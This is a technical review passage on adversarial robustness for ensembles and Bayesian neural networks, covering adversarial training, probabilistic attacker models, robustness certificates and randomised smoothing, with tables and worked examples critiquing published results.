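### Where the robustness of current ensembles comes from

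Adversarially training the members of an ensemble adds far more robustness than combining them does. In August 2024, the best models on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had robust accuracies of about 73% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100, judging by the margins that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported. Their own defence, without adversarial training, kept about 11% and 14% accuracy under the stronger attacks. With adversarial training added, they reported 78% and 51%, but Zhang and colleagues could not attack those models because they had not been released. In Sournac and colleagues' 2026 comparison, a single adversarially trained network kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

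Kariyappa and Qureshi separated the two effects in experiments where the attacker cannot see the weights. They compared GAL with an existing defence that trains on adversarial examples computed from other networks. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional design on CIFAR-10, under the strongest of five attacks with a limit of 0.03.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
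|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% |
| GAL | 82.4% | 35.0% |
| Adversarial examples from other networks | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| Both | 80.5% | 66.9% |

GAL added 26 points to an ordinary ensemble but only 7 when the training already included adversarial examples.

Diversity training can reduce robustness against an attacker who knows the weights. Yang and colleagues combined DVERGE with adversarial training in ensembles of five. The combination was more accurate on clean images and more robust to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but less robust to larger changes computed on the ensemble itself. They suggest that members of limited size must divide their capacity between robust features and diverse non-robust ones. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in many defences that their designers had combined with adversarial training, and attributed it to weak attacks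 during training.

Combining members that are already robust brings a smaller gain. For example, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) found a gain of four points from choosing randomly among five networks. The type of diversity training seems to matter little in newer designs. *Two is Better than One* (2025) tests a compact ensemble with four training methods, ADP, GAL, DVERGE and SoE. For ResNet-18 networks, switching methods changed each reported score by less than two points.

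## Putting the attacker into the Bayesian model

A standard posterior predictive treats every test input as if it came from the same source as the training data, even if an attacker chose it. For example, suppose half of the messages a spam filter receives are spam, and the word "free" appears in 90% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages. A message without the word then has a 10% probability of being spam. But if spammers delete the word 80% of the time, 82% of spam arrives without it, compared with 90% of legitimate messages. The correct probability is then 48%.

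To arrive at 48%, the filter needs a probability distribution over what attackers do. *Adversarial classification* (2018) derives one from the attacker's decision problem. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) treat the attacker's preferences and beliefs as uncertain, because real attackers hide their intentions. Game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's preferences and beliefs, which would let the defender work out exactly what the attacker will do and give every possible attack a probability of 0 or 1. Their method instead draws the attacker's preferences and beliefs at random, computes the best attack for each draw, and applies it to a randomly drawn clean input. If the result is close to the input the defender received, the method keeps the clean input as a possible original.

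### Inferring the clean input

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua extended this approach to BNNs and to regression in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, from October 2025. Their "adversarial channel" p(x′ | x, θ) is the probability that the attacker turns the clean input x into x′ when the network has weights θ. The defender sees only x′, and averages over the clean inputs that could have led to it:

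p(y | x′, data) = ∬ p(y | x, θ) p(x | x′, θ) p(θ | data) dx dθ

By Bayes' rule, p(x | x′, θ) is proportional to p(x′ | x, θ) p(x), so the defender needs a model of ordinary inputs as well as a model of attacks. Arce and colleagues use stored training images as the candidates for x. They weight each image by how likely the attacker would be to turn it into x′, then average the network's predictions for these images using those weights, without running the network on x′ itself.

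This method, called purification, has two versions. The offline version counts all posterior draws equally. The online version also uses x′ as evidence about the network's weights, so draws that make x′ more probable count more.

The formula assumes that once we know the clean input, the attack reveals nothing more about the label. This assumption fails for the spam filter, because only spammers delete the word. The formula would give a message without "free" a 43% probability of being spam instead of 48%, because it counts a tenth of the messages with a deleted word as honest.

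### Training a robust posterior

The other defence puts the attacker into the training data:

robust posterior ∝ p(θ) × Π (average of p(yᵢ | x′, θ) over attacks x′ on xᵢ)

It favours networks that give the training labels a high probability on average over the attacks the channel might produce, not just on clean images. Prediction works as in any other BNN and takes no extra time.

Purification assumes that the label depends on the clean input, whereas the robust posterior assumes that it depends on the altered one. Arce and colleagues used a linear model with Gaussian noise to prove that the resulting predictions differ. If the noise has the same variance as the clean inputs, purification halves the observed input before multiplying it by the estimated slope, while the robust posterior multiplies the observed input directly.

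Adversarial training appears as a limiting case of the robust posterior:

1. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the robust posterior is log p(θ) plus, for each training image, the logarithm of the average probability of its label.
2. Let the channel always produce the allowed input with the highest loss. The average then has only one term, and its logarithm is minus the worst-case loss.
3. Make the prior flat and keep only the most probable θ. This θ minimises the sum of the worst-case losses, which is the goal of adversarial training.

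Step 2 needs a channel that depends on the true label, since the label determines which input has the highest loss. But the product in the formula is then no longer a proper likelihood. Suppose an attacker can move a network's probability of "cat" anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. The worst-case probability of the true label is 0.3 if the image shows a cat and 0.2 if it shows a dog. These add up to 0.5, but the probabilities of all possible labels should add up to 1.

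*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* avoids this problem by using a Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to prior × exp(−loss) and allows any loss. For linear regression with noise variance σ² and a Euclidean limit δ, the worst-case loss on one example is, apart from a constant,

(|y − θ·x| + δ‖θ‖)² / 2σ²

The worst attack moves x along θ, which adds δ‖θ‖ to the error. If the original error is 0.5, θ has length 2 and δ is 0.1, the error grows to 0.7. The robust posterior therefore gives less weight to large coefficients.

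### Results on MNIST

Arce and colleagues tested both defences on a small convolutional BNN fitted by variational inference. The attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, the same distance as changing every pixel by 0.07. The table gives accuracy.

| Defence | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training (their baseline) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
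| Robust posterior, one-step attacks plus noise | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Robust posterior, attacks from a second network | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Robust posterior, mixed attacks | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Offline purification | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Online purification | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Under PGD, mixed attacks in training raised accuracy from 0.06 to 0.70, and online purification raised it to 0.81. The adversarial-training baseline reached only 0.14, but it is too weak to represent adversarial training in general. It was trained on one-step attacks mixed equally with clean images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD. In a regression task on Californian house prices, the same baseline had a typical error of 1.69 under PGD, compared with 0.43 for the undefended model.

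The robust posterior with one-step attacks used the same half-and-half recipe as the baseline but added Gaussian noise to the attacked images, and scored 0.67 instead of 0.14. Arce and colleagues credit their probabilistic formulation for the improvement. A simpler explanation is that random noise keeps the network from learning to resist one fixed step while remaining vulnerable to slightly different changes. Their experiments do not include a network trained on PGD, so they do not show that modelling the attacker probabilistically beats standard adversarial training. Every model compared was a BNN, so the experiments also do not show that the posterior over weights helps.

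The 81% robust accuracy reported for purification at a Euclidean limit of 2 may also be too high. Tramèr listed 72% as the best known for MNIST in 2022 at a limit of 2.1, so 81% would be remarkable for a method that averages five posterior draws over 100 training images. Arce and colleagues do not say whether their attacks took the purification step into account. If the attacks targeted only the underlying network, an attacker who knows about purification might do much better. Purification is also slow, taking about 2.5 seconds per image instead of 1.6 milliseconds.

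### Earlier adversarially trained BNNs

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, had already put a probability distribution over attacks. They argued that adversarial training ignores attackers who exceed the preset limit. Their method alternates between sampling an altered training set D̃ and sampling network weights θ:

- Attacker: p(D̃ | θ, D) ∝ exp(loss of θ on D̃ − α × cost of changing D into D̃)
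- Learner: p(θ | D̃) ∝ exp(−loss of θ on D̃) × p(θ)

Alternating between two conditional distributions in this way is called Gibbs sampling, and it yields a posterior only if some joint distribution has both as its conditionals. Arce and colleagues proved that no such joint distribution exists here. The learner's rule makes a network more probable when it does well on the data, but the attacker's rule makes data less probable when the network does well on it. A joint distribution cannot link networks and data in opposite directions. The rules would be compatible only if the altered training sets had the same order of difficulty for every network.

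The method may still work as a defence, and Arce and colleagues say their criticism does not concern its practical value. But its samples do not come from a posterior, so theorems about posteriors do not apply to them. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), one reviewer had already asked which joint distribution the method was sampling from. Another saw little improvement over the benchmarks and slightly worse results against small perturbations.

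*Adv-BNN*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, uses a worst-case attacker instead. For each training image, the method searches for a single change that raises the average loss over the posterior draws, then adjusts the mean and spread of every weight to lower that loss. Liu and colleagues found that a BNN alone was no more robust than an ordinary network, but reported large gains in robustness from adding adversarial training.

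In *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, Zimmermann showed that most of the gain came from testing with a weak single-draw attack. The table gives accuracy on STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images. All BNN results except the first use an attack that averages gradients over several draws.

| Method | No attack | Limit 0.035 | Limit 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, as Liu and colleagues reported | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
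| Adversarial training, retuned by Zimmermann | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one draw per attack step | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, also trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |
| IG-BNN | 64.3% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

Adv-BNN's lead disappeared with the better attack and a better-tuned baseline. Training Adv-BNN on the better attack restored a small lead, but Zimmermann thinks this may only reflect the choice of training settings.

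Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) introduced IG-BNN in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*. They confirmed Zimmermann's finding on CIFAR-10, where Adv-BNN's accuracy at a limit of 0.035 fell from the reported 45.4% to 37.7%. At 0.07 it was 8.1%, below the 10.3% of ordinary adversarial training. They suspected that Adv-BNN's Gaussian approximation covers only one peak of the posterior. IG-BNN trains several networks together and penalizes similar weights, which raised accuracy on STL-10 from 31.4% to 36.6% at a limit of 0.035. Adding a second penalty, for differences in epistemic uncertainty between clean and attacked images, raised it to 48.2%.

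The proof mentioned in the title does not support the second penalty. It states that the gap between the error rates on clean and attacked images is at most

1 − average of exp(r − λ × difference in epistemic uncertainty)

where r measures how well predictions on the two images match, and λ is zero or more. A positive λ can only make the exponential smaller and the bound larger, so the bound is tightest when λ = 0 and the difference in uncertainty drops out. The bound also covers only the adversarial examples that the attack generates, not every allowed change.

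The measured robustness depends heavily on the networks failing on different inputs. On CIFAR-10, the averaged prediction kept 75.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, but each network had 0% accuracy on the examples made for it at that limit. The attack also followed the average of the networks' gradients, which is the weaker option. Diverse ensembles such as ADP had also looked robust until researchers attacked them properly. Doan and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack, which was less effective than PGD. This makes severe gradient masking less likely but does not show that PGD found the worst changes.

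### When the attacker departs from the assumed distribution

A probabilistic attacker model gives correct probabilities on average over the attacks it assumes. If spammers stopped deleting "free", the filter would still give messages without the word a 48% probability of being spam, although only 10% of them would be. Real attackers also have a reason to do whatever the defender considers unlikely.

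If the real attacker's distribution of altered inputs is within τ of the assumed one in total variation for every clean input, a fixed classifier's error rates under the two distributions differ by at most τ. But an attacker who always submits the single most damaging version of an image is at the maximum distance of 1 from any attacker model that adds Gaussian noise, so the bound allows any error rate.

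The robust posterior can favour networks that a worst-case attacker always fools. Suppose the channel applies one of ten equally likely attacks to each image. Network A gives the true label a probability of 0.99 under nine of them and 0.01 under the tenth, while network B gives it 0.85 under all ten.

| Measure of loss | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the average probability (robust posterior) | 0.11 | 0.16 |
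| Average loss | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Worst-case loss (adversarial training) | 4.61 | 0.16 |

If networks A and B start with equal prior probability, the robust posterior favours A by about 124 to 1 after 100 such images. Yet an attacker who can choose freely always fools A and never fools B.

In practice, Arce and colleagues train on the average loss because it is easier to estimate, and this would favour B. But the preference for B also depends on the assumed probabilities. If the tenth attack had a probability of 1% instead of 10%, A's average loss would be 0.06, and A would again be better.

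A worst-case guarantee covers every attacker who stays within the limit, however they choose their attacks, because an average over allowed attacks can never exceed the maximum. It doesn't cover attackers who exceed the limit, whereas a probabilistic model can give some weight to larger changes.

Training on one distribution of attacks can still help against others. Arce and colleagues trained a model on a mix of random noise and one-step attacks of size 1, and it kept 70% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at size 2. In the experiments of *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, the bounds for random perturbations were also higher than the error measured under gradient attacks. Neither result guarantees robustness to untested attacks. For linear regression, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* does prove bounds on the worst-case loss, and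 these allow the attacker's limit to differ between training and testing.

A defender's model can also include the attacker's response to the defence. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) model a game in which the defender knows only the probability of each possible attacker objective. At equilibrium, no attacker with one of these objectives can gain by switching attacks. They showed that the equilibrium classifiers have a simple threshold form with few parameters, so approximately optimal ones are feasible to compute. The defender still has to list the possible objectives and their probabilities, and a posterior can be very sensitive to errors in such a prior.

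## Certificates for a given posterior and input

A certificate is a computed proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the prediction. It applies to the posterior a system uses, even if that posterior is a crude approximation.

### Two properties to certify

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a BNN at a given input. **Probabilistic robustness** is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior labels every allowed version of the input correctly. **Decision robustness** means that the prediction averaged over the posterior ranks the correct label first for every allowed version.

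Probabilistic robustness and robustness of the average prediction do not imply each other, since most draws can be right while their average is wrong, and the average can be robust when no draw is. For example, suppose each of ten equally weighted draws gives the true label a probability of 0.05 under one change to the input and 0.95 otherwise, and that change is different for each draw. No draw is robust, so probabilistic robustness is zero, but the average probability of the true label never falls below 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

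The first term also has another meaning. *BaB-prob* (2025) certifies "probabilistic robustness" for a network with fixed weights and random noise in its input.

### Boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues bound both properties by checking whole boxes of weights at once. For example, a network has two weights and outputs w₂ · max(0, w₁x) − 1, where a positive output is correct. The input x is 1, and an attacker can move it by up to 0.1.

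1. Sample weights from the posterior and put an interval around each. Suppose this gives w₁ between 1.8 and 2.2, and w₂ between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. Push the intervals for the input and the weights through the network together. The product w₁x lies between 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 and 2.2 × 1.1 = 2.42. Multiplying by w₂ and subtracting 1 gives an output between 0.46 and 1.66.
3. The output is always positive, so every network in the box is correct on every allowed input.
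4. Compute the posterior probability of the box. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, and each interval reaches two standard deviations either side of the mean, this is 0.954² = 0.91.
5. Repeat with more boxes and add up the probabilities of the safe ones, counting any overlap once.

The total is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. In this example, the bound is 91% after one box. Boxes in which every network can be fooled similarly give an upper bound.

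A certificate for the decision also needs to know how confident the safe networks are. An output of 0.46 corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the true label. Rounding down, 0.9 of the posterior gives the true label at least 0.6, and the other 0.1 might give it nothing. The averaged probability is therefore at least

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54

The bound exceeds one half by 0.04, so no allowed change can alter the decision. If we knew only that the safe networks were correct, we could assume no more than 0.5 for each, and the bound would be 0.45, too low to certify the decision. The margin is also small, so the certificate may not hold for the exact posterior if it differs from its approximation by more than 0.04 in total variation.

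The same calculation can certify abstention. Suppose that, at every allowed input, models with 0.9 of the posterior mass give each label a probability of at most 0.4. No label's averaged probability can then exceed 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46, so a classifier that answers only when this average is above 0.75 will abstain at every allowed input.

This bound on the decision uses the worst input for each box separately, as if the attacker could submit a different image to each network, so it doesn't capture the main way averaging can help. For the ten draws with different weaknesses, the bound is 0.05, although the average never falls below 0.86.

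With HMC or a stored set of draws, each box shrinks to a single network with a known share of the posterior, so the calculation certifies exactly the average that the system computes.

### How little of a posterior a box contains

In a network with many weights, even a fairly wide box contains almost none of the posterior probability. The table shows this for independent Gaussian weights and a box centred on their means.

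| Number of weights | Share of posterior within 3 standard deviations | Standard deviations needed to contain half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.995 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 4.5 |

This undermines many of the results that Wicker and colleagues report. Their largest experiment used 40 BNNs, each with one hidden layer of 125 units, for aircraft collision avoidance. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and, after a 61-hour calculation, reported that probabilistic robustness was above 98% in 74% of them. But they used only five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of the sampled weights. Each network has more than 1,000 weights, so five such boxes contain less than 0.01% of a Gaussian posterior, and by the paper's formula the lower bound cannot exceed 0.01%. The same problem affects their results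 for variational posteriors on MNIST and traffic signs.

An error in the code may be responsible. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found one in the code for the first version of the method, *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). The code merged the safe boxes' intervals for each weight before computing the probability. Suppose a network has two independent weights centred on zero. One safe box covers all cases in which both are positive, and another covers all cases in which both are negative. Each contains 25% of the posterior, so the correct total is 50%. The merged intervals would cover every value of each weight, so the code would have returned 100%.

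Batten and colleagues corrected the code and improved the method. They start with a small box and enlarge it until the safety check fails. A second version uses the network's gradient to enlarge the box further in directions that do not make the output less safe. The table shows the average lower bound on probabilistic robustness on MNIST for this version and for fixed boxes, with the same number of safety checks for each.

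| Hidden layers × units | Per-pixel limit | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 150 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

The growing boxes more than doubled the bound for networks with one hidden layer. The largest limit in the table is still a twelfth of the customary 0.3, and the method certified nothing for the largest network. Batten and colleagues also obtained a bound of 35.6% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but they list the input perturbation as 0, so this result covers uncertainty about the weights but no attack.

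The posteriors in these tests were also extremely narrow. The weights had standard deviations of about 0.00001 in the networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 units per layer, and about 0.001 in the other two. For an image with 100 fully bright pixels and the rest black, consider a box that reaches 4.5 standard deviations s either side of each weight's mean. The interval for a hidden unit's input has to allow for all 100 weights being off by 4.5s in the same direction, so it reaches 450s either side. In actual draws the deviations mostly cancel, and the input's standard deviation is only 10s. The interval reaches just 0.0045 either side when s = 0.00001, which has little effect on the check, but 45 either side when s = 0.1, which makes the check useless.

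Draws from a posterior this narrow are almost identical. For one of the networks, 89% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%, so for each of these images, either nearly all the draws were provably safe or almost none were. An exact posterior would be much wider, at least for the weights on pixels that are always black, which keep the full spread of the prior.

Checking a box of weights exactly would give tighter results than using intervals, but it is very hard. Verifying a network is NP-complete even when its weights are fixed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies networks whose stored weights may contain faults and proves that checking safety for a whole region of weights is ∀ℝ-complete, or as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. Polynomials appear because the weights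 of successive layers multiply each other.

### Averaging over weights first

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) averages over the weights before searching for the worst input, so it doesn't need boxes of weights. It starts with the last layer, averages over that layer's random weights, and bounds the resulting function of the layer's inputs above and below with piecewise linear functions. It then repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the image. The final bounds cover the whole Gaussian posterior.

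On MNIST, the average certified limit per pixel was 0.015 for one hidden layer of 64 units, 0.0073 for two such layers and 0.0032 for three. The method bounds the decision itself, so these certificates are valid for decision robustness. But the largest is only a twentieth of the customary limit of 0.3. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the best average was 0.00011, nearly 300 times smaller than 8/255. The true limits may be larger, because the bounds get looser with each layer. The calculation took about two seconds for the CIFAR-10 networks.

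An earlier method certified somewhat larger changes for the convolutional networks, but only after cutting off each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations. Adams and colleagues calculate that for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, cutting at three standard deviations leaves 0.1% of the posterior, so a certificate for that part doesn't cover the model in use.

### Estimates from sampled networks

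Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate probabilistic robustness by polling. They sample networks from the posterior, verify each one with a method for ordinary networks, and count how many are safe. To estimate the true share to within θ, with a probability of at most γ of being further off, the number of draws must exceed

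ln(2/γ) / 2θ²

For ±0.05 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 draws. This number does not depend on how many weights the network has or how wide the posterior is, so the approach avoids the main problem with boxes, but there is a 5% risk that the estimate is off by more than 0.05. The formula also assumes independent draws, whereas successive HMC samples are correlated.

Sampling networks from the posterior can also certify a decision. Suppose 95% of 738 sampled networks provably assign the true label a probability of at least 0.6 at every allowed input. Then, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of the posterior does so, and the posterior-averaged probability of the true label is at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is enough to make it the predicted label.

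Verifying each sampled network is the slow step. Cardelli and colleagues accepted an error of ±0.075 at 92.5% confidence, which needs at most 292 sampled networks, and stopped earlier when nearly all of them gave the same result. They verified networks with 512 hidden units that told 1s from 7s, but their verifier was too slow for whole images, so they let the attacker change only a small patch. For all ten digits and for traffic signs, they attacked each sampled network with FGSM or PGD instead of verifying it. Those results only show how many sampled networks resisted these attacks, and a stronger attack might fool more of them.

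In the tests with verified networks, dropout behaved almost like a single network. Its estimated robustness dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 as the allowed input change grew. With HMC, the estimated robustness fell gradually because the sampled networks differed more.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is easier to certify than a BNN because it has no random weights to search over and its posterior mean is an explicit sum of kernel values, Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). With an RBF kernel, each term depends only on the distance to one training point, and an attacker who moves the input by ε changes that distance by at most ε.

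Suppose the length scale is 1, and there are two training points. One has coefficient +1 and lies 0.5 from the test input, and the other has coefficient −1 and lies 1.5 away. If ε is 0.1, the first distance is at most 0.6 and the second at least 1.4. The mean is then at least

exp(−0.6²/2) − exp(−1.4²/2) = 0.84 − 0.38 = 0.46

With two classes and a Gaussian posterior for the raw output, the sign of the mean decides the label, so no allowed change can flip it.

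Such a certificate does not hold for a finite BNN. Cardelli and colleagues note that their earlier method for Gaussian processes applies to fully connected BNNs only in the limit of infinite width, and that nobody can compute the error for a finite network.

### Training for certifiability

One way to get stronger certificates is to train the network so that the bounds are tight. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) changes the likelihood in Bayes' rule by replacing the probability of each training image's true label with a lower bound on that probability over all allowed changes to the image. It computes this bound by passing intervals through the network. The posterior then gives more weight to networks that are provably robust on the training images.

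Because this is a lower bound, raising it above 0.5 would guarantee a correct answer. Raising the value found by an attack gives no such guarantee, because the attack may have missed a worse input. For example, if the true worst-case probability is 0.40, intervals might prove that it is at least 0.30, while an attack might only find an input where the probability is 0.55.

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes a related method that samples several networks at each training step and applies interval bounds to each. The paper adapts the idea to variational autoencoders, which also have random components.

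Training for tight bounds can greatly reduce accuracy. Wicker and colleagues trained a convolutional BNN with 471,000 parameters to tell two kinds of German traffic sign apart. Ordinary training gave 98% accuracy, but they could not certify any images. Training with the interval bound cut accuracy to 72%. They then reported certificates for 54% of images at a perturbation limit of 2/255, but these relied on three boxes of weights that contain practically none of the posterior probability.

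### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for much larger networks by classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common label.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image.
2. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, the whole cloud moves by r.
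3. In the worst case, the region with that label is a half-space and the attacker moves straight out of it. The probability of the label is then still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. This stays above one half, so the label cannot change, as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. This is equivalent to changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.04. At p = 0.9, the radius falls to 0.64.

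In practice, p has to be estimated. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, we can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Certifying a radius of 2 with the same noise would require p to be at least 0.99997, which takes about 218,000 copies, all with the same label. *LipNeXt* (2026) names two drawbacks of smoothing, that it takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and that a small share of the certificates, usually below 0.1%, may be false. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast a network's output can change, which gives certificates without any risk of error, and extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters.

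Smoothing also works with a BNN. Each noisy copy of the input can go through a fresh draw from the posterior, so p becomes the probability over both the noise and the weights. The number of weights no longer matters. But the guarantee comes entirely from the input noise. A single network with the same p has the same certified radius, and without noise the radius is zero, however much the posterior draws differ. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original posterior predictive.

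*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* shows that smoothing is a special case of purification, one of the defences that model the attacker. In this case, the assumed attacker adds Gaussian noise and a point estimate replaces the posterior.

Many smoothing systems remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to denoise images, before classifying the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise make the classifier less accurate. Training the classifier to withstand these errors gave the best certified results so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

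In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) extend smoothing to regression with random predictors, including BNNs. Ordinary averaging is a problem here because if a model predicts that another car will either turn left now or wait, the average is a path the car will not take. Their method groups the predictions into clusters, averages within each cluster, and bounds the probability that the output leaves a set of regions around the clusters. When used to control a drone, it led to 90% fewer collisions than the best existing smoothing method.

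### Why certificates are compatible with the general limits

The concentration theorems limit the share of inputs that can be far from every error. A particular input can still be that far, and a certificate proves that it is.

In the Gaussian case, if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, at least Φ(−2.33 + 1.16), or 12%, of inputs lie within 1.16 of an error. A method can therefore certify correct answers at that radius for at most 88% of inputs, though it may be able to certify any input that is farther from an error. This limit may be higher for photographs, which are less concentrated.

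In use, a system receives the altered image, not the original. If it computes a certified radius of 1.16 around the altered image, the certificate proves that any original within that distance gets the same label. That label is correct only if the model would have classified the original correctly.
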